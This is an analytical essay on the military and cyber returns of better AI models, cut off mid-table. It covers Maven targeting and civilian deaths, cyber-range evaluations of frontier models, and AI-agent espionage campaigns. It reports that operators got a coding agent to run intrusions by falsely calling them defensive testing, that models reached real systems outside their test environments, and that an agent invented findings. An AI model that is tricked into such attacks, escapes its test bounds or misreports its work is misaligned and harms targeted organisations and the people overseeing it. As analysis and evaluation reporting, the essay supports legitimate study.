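The shortage of interceptors seems to have influenced decisions the most. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned President Trump in July that it could make American forces and allies harder to protect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the shortage reportedly helped persuade Trump to call off a major attack, even after the Pentagon had moved weapons to the Middle East from Asia and Europe. The number of interceptors a defender needs depends on how much the enemy launches, so better targeting could save interceptors by helping to destroy launchers before they fire. A longer list of targets does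 not otherwise reduce the number needed.

CSIS nevertheless judged that enough munitions remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran. The greater danger was that the United States would lack them in a war with China. Faster targeting can increase that danger by letting the military use up munitions sooner. The Pentagon has begun to apply Maven to supply, the new bottleneck. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the system now handles logistics and supply-chain data, and that the war exposed a need for better planning 90 days ahead.

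Computing power could also become a limit. Maven's peak daily token use rose about 45-fold from one month to the next, to roughly 20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon could keep up with demand. But token use only measures how much the military used the system, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of the results.

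### Effects on the fighting

The best case for an operational gain concerns the safety of aircrews. On the first day of the war, a small team in Air Force Special Operations Command saw that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk from Iranian defences. The latest intelligence on those defences was Top Secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert it to a lower classification and get it to a cockpit. The team built AI "bots" that did this in two or three seconds under human supervision. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, told the Senate that he had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

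That is a speed-up of between 400 and 900 times. A mobile missile launcher can move or switch on its radar in less than 20 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may be useless. Cutting the delay further, from three seconds to one, would add very little, so the benefit of speed seems to level off once warnings arrive quickly enough. The tool also owed more to the team that spotted the problem than to progress in models, since Conley described people applying tools that were already available. He has not published the data, and any count of aircraft saved depends on a guess about how many Iran would otherwise have shot down.

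The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Cooper said that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power abroad. Lieutenant General James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed that the strikes had significantly degraded Iran's forces, but told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to Fox News.

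Both assessments can be true, but the difference matters a lot for shipping. Suppose a few attacks a month are enough to keep most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Destroying four-fifths of Iran's launchers would then restore very little trade. Most of the benefit would come from destroying the last fifth, which is probably the best hidden. In July Cooper reported that two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. Four months later, Iran was still attacking the few tankers that entered the strait.

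No public evidence separates the damage that AI made possible from the damage that American aircraft and missiles would have done anyway.

### More strikes and more mistakes

A count of targets struck includes mistaken strikes as well as correct ones. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If old data was the main cause, a more capable model working from the same data might have made the same mistake, unless it could detect that the data was old.

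Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often follow from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster. At an error rate of 1%, for example, a force makes 10 mistakes when it strikes 1,000 targets and 130 when it strikes 13,000. To keep the number of mistakes from rising, a force that strikes more targets has to reduce its error rate by the same factor.

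The only published before-and-after comparison of Maven in combat concerns a much earlier version. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, compares Airwars' records of American strikes in Somalia from the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. Special forces there received Maven's computer vision that month, according to Manson's reporting.

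Alleged American strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. The increase in strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the rise to 0.52 deaths per strike.

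This cannot show that Maven caused the increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes. Those changes alone might explain both increases. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it. There was also no similar country without Maven to serve as a control. The death counts are minimums that depend on local reporting.

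The Somali figures count against the simple claim that AI made targeting more precise, because greater precision should have reduced harm per strike unless something else raised it. Shabibi found no evidence of such an improvement. The figures are weak evidence about Claude or the computer vision of 2026. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, though they probably did better in Somalia because they were trained on drone footage from there. Palantir says its technology helps protect civilians.

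Better detection can still lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account. If he was right, nobody correctly identified the people in the vehicle that Maven had found.

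### Did the campaign achieve its aims?

Trump's aims at the start of the war ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. Despite the deal, American strikes resumed in July and paused later that month, and the two sides were exchanging attacks again in early September, according to Bose, Pamuk and Slattery (2026), in *Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify*.

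In late November, O'Connor described a war with no conclusive victory in sight. Khamenei's son led Iran, Iranian forces were still striking American positions in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Trump and his vice president had acknowledged that the conflict probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections. Whatever the strikes achieved militarily, they had not produced the political result Trump wanted.

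Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether striking more of them wins a war. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the United States also counted sorties and bombs but learned little from the counts about whether it was winning.

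Maven's defenders can reply that this criticism applies to the war, not the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their designers intended. Bombing can destroy a missile factory, but no targeting system could guarantee that Iran's next government would give up its nuclear ambitions. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI, which suggests that the problem long predates Maven.

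The reply defends Maven's engineers well, but it does not raise the return on their work. If bombing could not achieve the aims, a version of Maven that processed 10,000 targets a day would not have achieved them either. The same software might be worth far more in a war with narrower aims, such as stopping an invasion fleet by destroying enough of its ships. The outcome in Iran also does not prove that Maven was worthless there. Without it, the United States might have lost more aircraft or needed thousands more staff. But it might instead have fought a slower war and kept more of its missiles.

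## Does offensive cyber power rise smoothly or in jumps?

Cyber operations give the best view of how results change from one model to the next, because a model can break into a computer network without aircraft or missiles. In the war with Iran, faster targeting still needed both to hurt the enemy. Testers can also run several generations of models against the same simulated network, but they can't rerun a war with each model.

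### How testers score an attack

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, breaks into one machine and sets up lasting access to it. The attacker then obtains credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges and moves to other machines until it reaches its objective, typically control of the whole network.

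In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests one skill at a time, the tester hides a piece of data that the model can reach only by exploiting a weakness. A cyber range is a simulated network of machines and services that tests the whole sequence of steps in an attack. The model has to plan its own way through the network and recover when something fails.

The success rate on the single-skill challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). How much the gain matters depends on who is using the model. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave people eight hours with chatbots from August 2025, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. By April 2026 the agent Claude Code, which runs commands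 itself, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Novices with that agent can do something that was previously impossible for them. A government's professional hackers could presumably solve the same challenges already, so the agent only saves them time.

Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, tested how well 18 American and Chinese models could attack a single network. In the first round, all but one got in, but only one carried out the full attack sequence. Of the others, some stopped soon after entry, two obtained credentials, and several moved between machines or took control of the network. This spread suggests that the ability to attack is not all or nothing.

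### Steps completed and attacks finished

AISI has the longest public series of results on a single cyber range, The Last Ones. The range simulates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, and AISI planted an attack route through it. The route has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected database.

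In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of a test attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before then. But AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had averaged 16, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

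In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reported that by July the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten. The average rose by about six steps each time, from 16 to 22 to 28.5, while the share of finished attacks rose from zero to 30% and then to 60% or more.

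Much of the difference arises because a model must get every step right to finish an attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attacks, and one that got each right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of finished attacks. The steps in the real range are not equally hard, however. A model that failed each step at random 3.7% of the time would complete only 18 steps on average, four fewer than Mythos Preview's average, which suggests that a few difficult steps late in the attack stopped many of its attempts.

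The length of the tasks that models can complete is a second measure of the trend. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, using a method similar to METR's for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. A study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

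Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had too few tasks hard enough to measure these models. Only six tasks took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, despite a tight token limit.

### From no successes to no failures

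AISI responded with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

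AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The range had taken five months to build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

That is the largest possible jump in a success rate. But the security company Irregular found a different pattern when it tested two of the same models on exercises with graded scores. The table compares the AISI result with the figures in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

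| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and devices, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and devices, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real software and devices, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Short exercises, attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
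| Short exercises, evasion | 51% | 52% |

On the longer tests, GPT-6 Astra was roughly twice as good as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more than four times as good in the easy category, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had much of the ability already. On Zero Energy, this large improvement seems to have shown up as a change from failure to success because a run counted as a success only if the model completed the whole test. AISI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so part of the jump could come from the budget that AISI chose.

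A pass-or-fail test also cannot measure further progress once models always pass. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

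The test conditions make the result hard to apply to a real target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarizes AISI's account of them. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, as they might be for a government customer but not for the public. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Zero Energy was therefore a better test of moving through a network than of getting into one. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

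Officials nevertheless treated the result as a jump. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared the same week. AISI judged that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

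The evidence for jumps is stronger. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile phone, but that its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests show a similar gap. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws but 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months, according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

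Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Attacking a real company successfully therefore doesn't always require the ability that Zero Energy measured.

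### What a break-in is worth to a state

An intelligence service that breaks into a ministry's network benefits only once it takes something useful. Staying in the network is often the most valuable next step, because next month's messages may matter more than this month's. The operation's value then depends on how long the service goes undetected.

If defenders have a 10% chance each month of discovering an intruder, the intruder keeps its access for ten months on average. Halving that chance doubles the average to 20 months. Cutting the time it takes to break in from 42.6 hours to 15.4, the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, adds little more than a day of access. For long-term spying, a model that hides better is therefore worth far more than one that breaks in faster.

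Evading detection is also the skill where progress looks weakest. Irregular's evasion score rose only from 51% to 52% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while almost everything else improved. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March the NCSC found the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI's early ranges didn't penalize models for setting off alerts, so those results don't show how a model would behave if its operator told it to avoid detection above all else.

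Other missions depend less on staying hidden. An air force that wants to disable an enemy's radar network on the first night of a war needs access that works at the right moment, and it may not care who finds out the next day. Speed and reliability could both be decisive. A commander will not send aircraft if the cyberattack they depend on works only 30% of the time, so raising that rate to nearly 100% could matter more to the commander than any earlier progress.

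Low cost helps mainly by allowing more attempts. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. No service has 6,000 equally valuable targets, and people or software must review what each intrusion collects. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to help hostile states work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without changing their aims.

A state that gains a new attack capability may not have it to itself for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to release it for download, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos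 Preview first did so.

### State espionage with AI

Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented case in November 2025, reporting that a group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got the model to do the work by falsely describing it as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

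Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's work because it sometimes overstated or invented findings. The tools were mostly ordinary and publicly available. The group gained the ability to attack many organisations at once with few people, which is a gain in output more than in intelligence.

A case from July 2026 went further. The Israeli security firm Dream described a four-day operation in which eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, searched for weaknesses and changed tactics when blocked. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* in identifying the victim as Taiwan and the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents compromised 85 accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records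 and reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

The Chinese state's responsibility is less certain than some headlines imply. Dream named no specific group, and according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*, the main evidence is signs that the attackers used simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. TechRadar reported that Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment and that China did not respond to requests.

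A state-aligned Asian group broke into 70 organisations in more than 37 countries over about a year, or about one every five days, according to Palo Alto Networks research reported by Claims Journal (2026). The agents in Taiwan reached a government and at least eight connected organisations in four days. The comparison is loose, because moving through connected organisations is easier than breaking into separate ones across many countries, and no outsider has assessed the value of what either group stole. The larger campaign's targets included three finance ministries and a national parliament, and what it took from them may have been worth much more than personnel files.

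Some AI-assisted attackers have also been careless. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Hunt found a China-linked espionage campaign that had built Claude Code and DeepSeek's model into its operations. The operators had left attack scripts, logs and stolen code in an open directory, which led Hunt to the campaign. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who used an AI agent to scan more than 460 targets, breached three of them and accidentally leaked his own files.

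These cases probably understate what states can do. The public learns only of operations that somebody discovered, and the best-run services are the least likely to leave their logs on an open server. American and British agencies publish almost nothing about their own use of AI for hacking, so the Chinese cases are weak evidence that China is ahead.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's developers. Once they fix it and users install the fix, no attacker can exploit it, not even an intelligence service that had kept it secret. Those who expect AI to favour defenders add that developers can use a model to check new code before release, so that flaws never reach users. As fewer flaws remain, attackers would need better models to find them.

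AI has already helped defenders find and fix software flaws. At the end of a two-year DARPA competition in August 2025, AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software without human help. A month earlier, Google's agent Big Sleep had identified a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for developers to fix it before anyone exploited it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by the autumn of 2026, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month.

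Finding more flaws can also give attackers more to work with, even if they exploit only a small, steady share. If researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% each year, the number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000. But the number of flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks, and one flaw in a popular product can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones.

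Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If researchers report 100 flaws a week and each takes ten weeks to repair, 1,000 are waiting at any time. If AI raises the number of reports to 500 a week, each repair has to take two weeks to keep the backlog at 1,000. Finding a flaw improves security only after someone repairs it, and a published repair can show attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it.

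Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers would gain more from AI because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses one attempt, but a hospital whose own agent does the same may have to cancel operations, so it will want people to approve each change. Britain's experience since then fits his prediction so far. In September and early November, officials said that repairs were at a record rate but attacks had not yet risen comparably. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Some of those attacks might also have happened without AI.

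Better code does little to protect machines that nobody updates. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to attacks on longstanding weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on organisations with small budgets and old systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot make use of AI defences. New software may not be better either, because people with little training now use AI to write code that nobody checks.

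Both sides of this argument could be right about different targets. As models improve, a well-funded ministry that runs current software and installs security patches within days may become harder to break into, while a water company with control equipment from the 1990s may become easier. A rival state that wants to do harm can choose the water company. Replacing that equipment could then improve the defending state's security more than access to the next frontier model would.

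## How much do better models improve intelligence and planning?

An intelligence service that has broken into a ministry's network still has to read what it stole, interpret it and help someone decide what to do. AI can help with each task, but its results get harder to check from one task to the next. A linguist can compare a model's translation with the original message, but nobody can check a plan to defeat an enemy, or a forecast of the enemy's next move, until events have played out. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that even then the answer may be unclear, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false correlation can work.

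### Reading more, faster

A targeting staff of 20 replaced 2,000 in the XVIII Airborne Corps, but large savings don't always need a frontier model. In 2007 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, responded to the growing threat of roadside bombs in Iraq with a system called Real Time Regional Gateway. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports of enemy movements. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that processing the data inside Iraq cut the time it took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Goldman works for the NSA, so this is partly the agency's account of its own success. But the system predates modern language models by more than a decade, and the gain came from combining sources and processing the data closer to the troops.

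Once a report arrives within minutes, a faster model can save only a few minutes more. A model may add more value by reading material that nobody had time to read. Suppose an agency collects a million messages a day and its linguists read 10,000. A model that reads them all increases coverage a hundredfold, but the value rises by less because the linguists were already choosing the messages that looked most promising. They may still have missed a plot whose members used unfamiliar code words. After a model has read everything, the agency can gain only by understanding the messages better or collecting more of them.

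The information collected can limit how well even a very good method works. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule to plot the course on which a fighter would meet a German bomber. According to Grossman and Goldman, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude, which a more sophisticated rule could not have supplied.

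Checking a model's work can also use up the time the model saves. Suppose an analyst takes four minutes to read a report, or one minute to read a model's summary of it. In eight hours, the analyst can read 120 reports without the model. With the model, the analyst can get through 96 if every summary has to be checked against the original, 160 if half do, 240 if a quarter do, and 480 if none do. Better models therefore bring increasing returns for a while, as the analyst learns to trust them, until the time needed to read the summaries becomes the limit.

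That trust could be misplaced. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of US Air Force intelligence by the research organisation RAND, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) warn that analysts who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to make sense of data themselves. Analysts presumably need the same skills to notice a model's mistakes. Warren and colleagues recommend teaching analysts to use the limits of a system's training data to predict how it will fail. They also found that older AI, which follows rules written by experts, remains useful.

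Grossman and Goldman go further and argue that armed forces don't need the most advanced model. They think it matters more to understand the data well enough to build and use an adequate model, and they see the shortage of high-quality data on warfare as a fundamental limitation. As evidence that small models can suffice, they cite specialised ones that found some of the same software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. But finding some of the flaws is a much easier test than completing a whole attack, where newer models did far better than older ones.

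Secrecy rules limit what a model can read and who can see the result, which can cause delays. In the war with Iran, AI tools removed one delay by lowering the classification of warnings to aircrews within seconds. However, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that certifying new software for classified command networks might take months. A model may therefore be old by the time security officials approve it for use.

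### Forecasting what an enemy will do

Pfaff describes a pattern-recognition model that flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual. The vehicles are too spread out for a defensive position but too irregularly placed for an attack. They might be a feint or might be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. The soldiers search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support one explanation over the other. A better model can help by proposing an explanation that nobody had considered and identifying what evidence would test it. It can't help much if the enemy has kept its radios off and its trucks under cover.

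Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had recently become able to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. They cite two papers, from 2024 and 2025, but the title of one describes models only as "approaching" human level. Both papers predate the frontier models of late 2026, which may well forecast better. A single comparison with experts also can't show much about how the returns grow with capability, because that depends on how much accuracy each new generation adds.

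There are mathematical reasons to expect diminishing returns in accuracy. Researchers commonly grade forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available evidence supports a probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

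A better forecaster can reduce its own error to zero, but the uncertainty left by the evidence remains. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a country will mobilise its army. A forecaster who is 20 percentage points off will have an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Halving that error to 10 points improves the score to 0.22, and halving it again improves it only to 0.2125. A forecaster who says exactly 70% would still average 0.21.

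New information can lower that floor. If a spy reports that the order to mobilise has gone out, the probability might rise to 95%, and the best possible average score would fall to about 0.05. In this example, the spy's report improves the forecast far more than any better model could. But some events remain unpredictable because nothing has yet determined them. In June 1914, nobody could have predicted, with any amount of analysis, that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver would take a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stop near his assassin.

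Better models might still extend what intelligence can discover by finding evidence where people see none. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually make a good guess at what ministers said in a secret meeting, because human behaviour is more predictable than it seems. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told them that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". If so, some events that seem unpredictable follow patterns that nobody has noticed. A government can vary its routines to make them harder to predict, but this also makes its own work harder.

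A small gain in accuracy can have a large effect on a single decision. Suppose a government will evacuate its embassy if it puts the chance of a coup above 30%. A better model that raises the estimate from 25% to 35% would trigger an evacuation that could save the staff, but one that raises it from 80% to 90% wouldn't change the decision. Over hundreds of decisions with different thresholds, these uneven effects would probably average out to a fairly smooth gain.

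Governments may also struggle to tell which model is better. Suppose one model's forecasts are right 80% of the time and another's 75%. If the models answer separate sets of questions, each has to answer about 1,100 before a standard statistical test can reliably tell them apart. A state can collect that many results on elections and troop movements, but not on whether a particular rival will start a nuclear war.

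### Can hiding keep pace with finding?

Uncertainty is harder to remove when an enemy is deliberately creating it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, examines hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, central versus local command, and cyber offence versus defence. It recommends that the US military use AI for deception.

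The RAND report describes "fog of war machines", software that uses AI to plan deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, such software could coordinate physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. It could also reveal some real forces on purpose to add to the confusion. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, had proposed the idea years earlier. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that hiders have an advantage because they know everything about their own forces, whereas finders must build their algorithms from incomplete and possibly false data. Commanders have often avoided deception because it uses up resources and can backfire if the enemy sees through it, but software that plans it systematically could make it more routine.

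An army can offset improvements in an enemy's target-recognition model by deploying more decoys. Suppose it hides 20 missile launchers among 80 decoys, and the enemy's model classifies each object correctly 90% of the time. The model correctly identifies 18 launchers and mistakes 8 decoys for launchers. A model that is right 99% of the time identifies about 20 launchers and mistakes only about one decoy for a launcher. To bring the number of false targets back to 8, the army would need 800 decoys. Cutting the model's error rate by a factor of ten therefore means the army needs ten times as many decoys, which may be affordable if they are inflatable but ruinously expensive if they need engines and radars.

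RAND's strongest point is that no model can analyse information it lacks. If every sensor receives the same signal from a decoy as from a launcher, even a perfect model can only assign each of the 100 objects a 20% chance of being real. But perfect imitation is difficult. A real launcher has a crew and needs fuel, so a good model might detect that no truck visits a decoy. Better models can therefore make cheap decoys useless and force the hider to pay for more convincing ones. Once the hider has done so, a new sensor would help the finder more than a new model.

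The evidence does not settle whether detection or deception is winning. War on the Rocks reports that Ukraine confused Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022, but that was before the current generation of AI. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, judges AI better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered scene, but also easy to fool. A RAND report is more sceptical about one way of fooling it, designing patterns that make a model overlook an object. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the enemy's system and are hard to carry out in the field, and combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. Cheaper methods of deception often work better, which is consistent with Ukraine's experience.

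### Is combining sensor data too hard for any computer?

Hiding could keep working, according to ScienceBlog, because combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard". The software has to decide which detections come from the same object. If two sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two lists, and a third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. Known algorithms find the best match between two lists quickly, but with three or more lists the general problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved.

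This is a weaker reason than the lack of information, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most real cases are easier. For example, two sightings 50 kilometres apart in the same minute can't be the same truck, so software can discard most possible matches at once. The software also doesn't need to find the best answer. Delivery companies plan routes every day by solving NP-hard problems approximately, and a map that puts 95% of enemy vehicles in the right place would be good enough for most generals.

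Geist and Blumenthal reply that approximations sometimes give wrong answers, which an enemy could exploit. They add that the systems of 2019 worked fairly well when there was little noise or clutter, but much worse in difficult conditions. A hider can create such conditions by crowding identical decoys together. However, the hider would need to know a good deal about the finder's software to exploit a specific flaw in it.

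A recent discovery has also weakened the theory about how hard these problems are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, so each added variable multiplies the worst-case solving time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support. But an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow. For example, one that took 2^√n steps would need about 10^30 steps for a problem with 10,000 variables. P versus NP also remains open, so the hardest cases may still have no fast solution.

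None of this helps identify the 20 launchers among identical decoys. A computer with unlimited speed would still assign each object a 20% chance of being a launcher.

### Trials of AI in staff planning

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In a typical experiment, six companies and one military team spend two weeks building software for one step of managing an air battle. The Air Force then compares the results with those of crews working without AI. In May 2026 a larger version, MASH, linked three of the steps.

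| Experiment | Task | People without AI | With AI | Quality of the AI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
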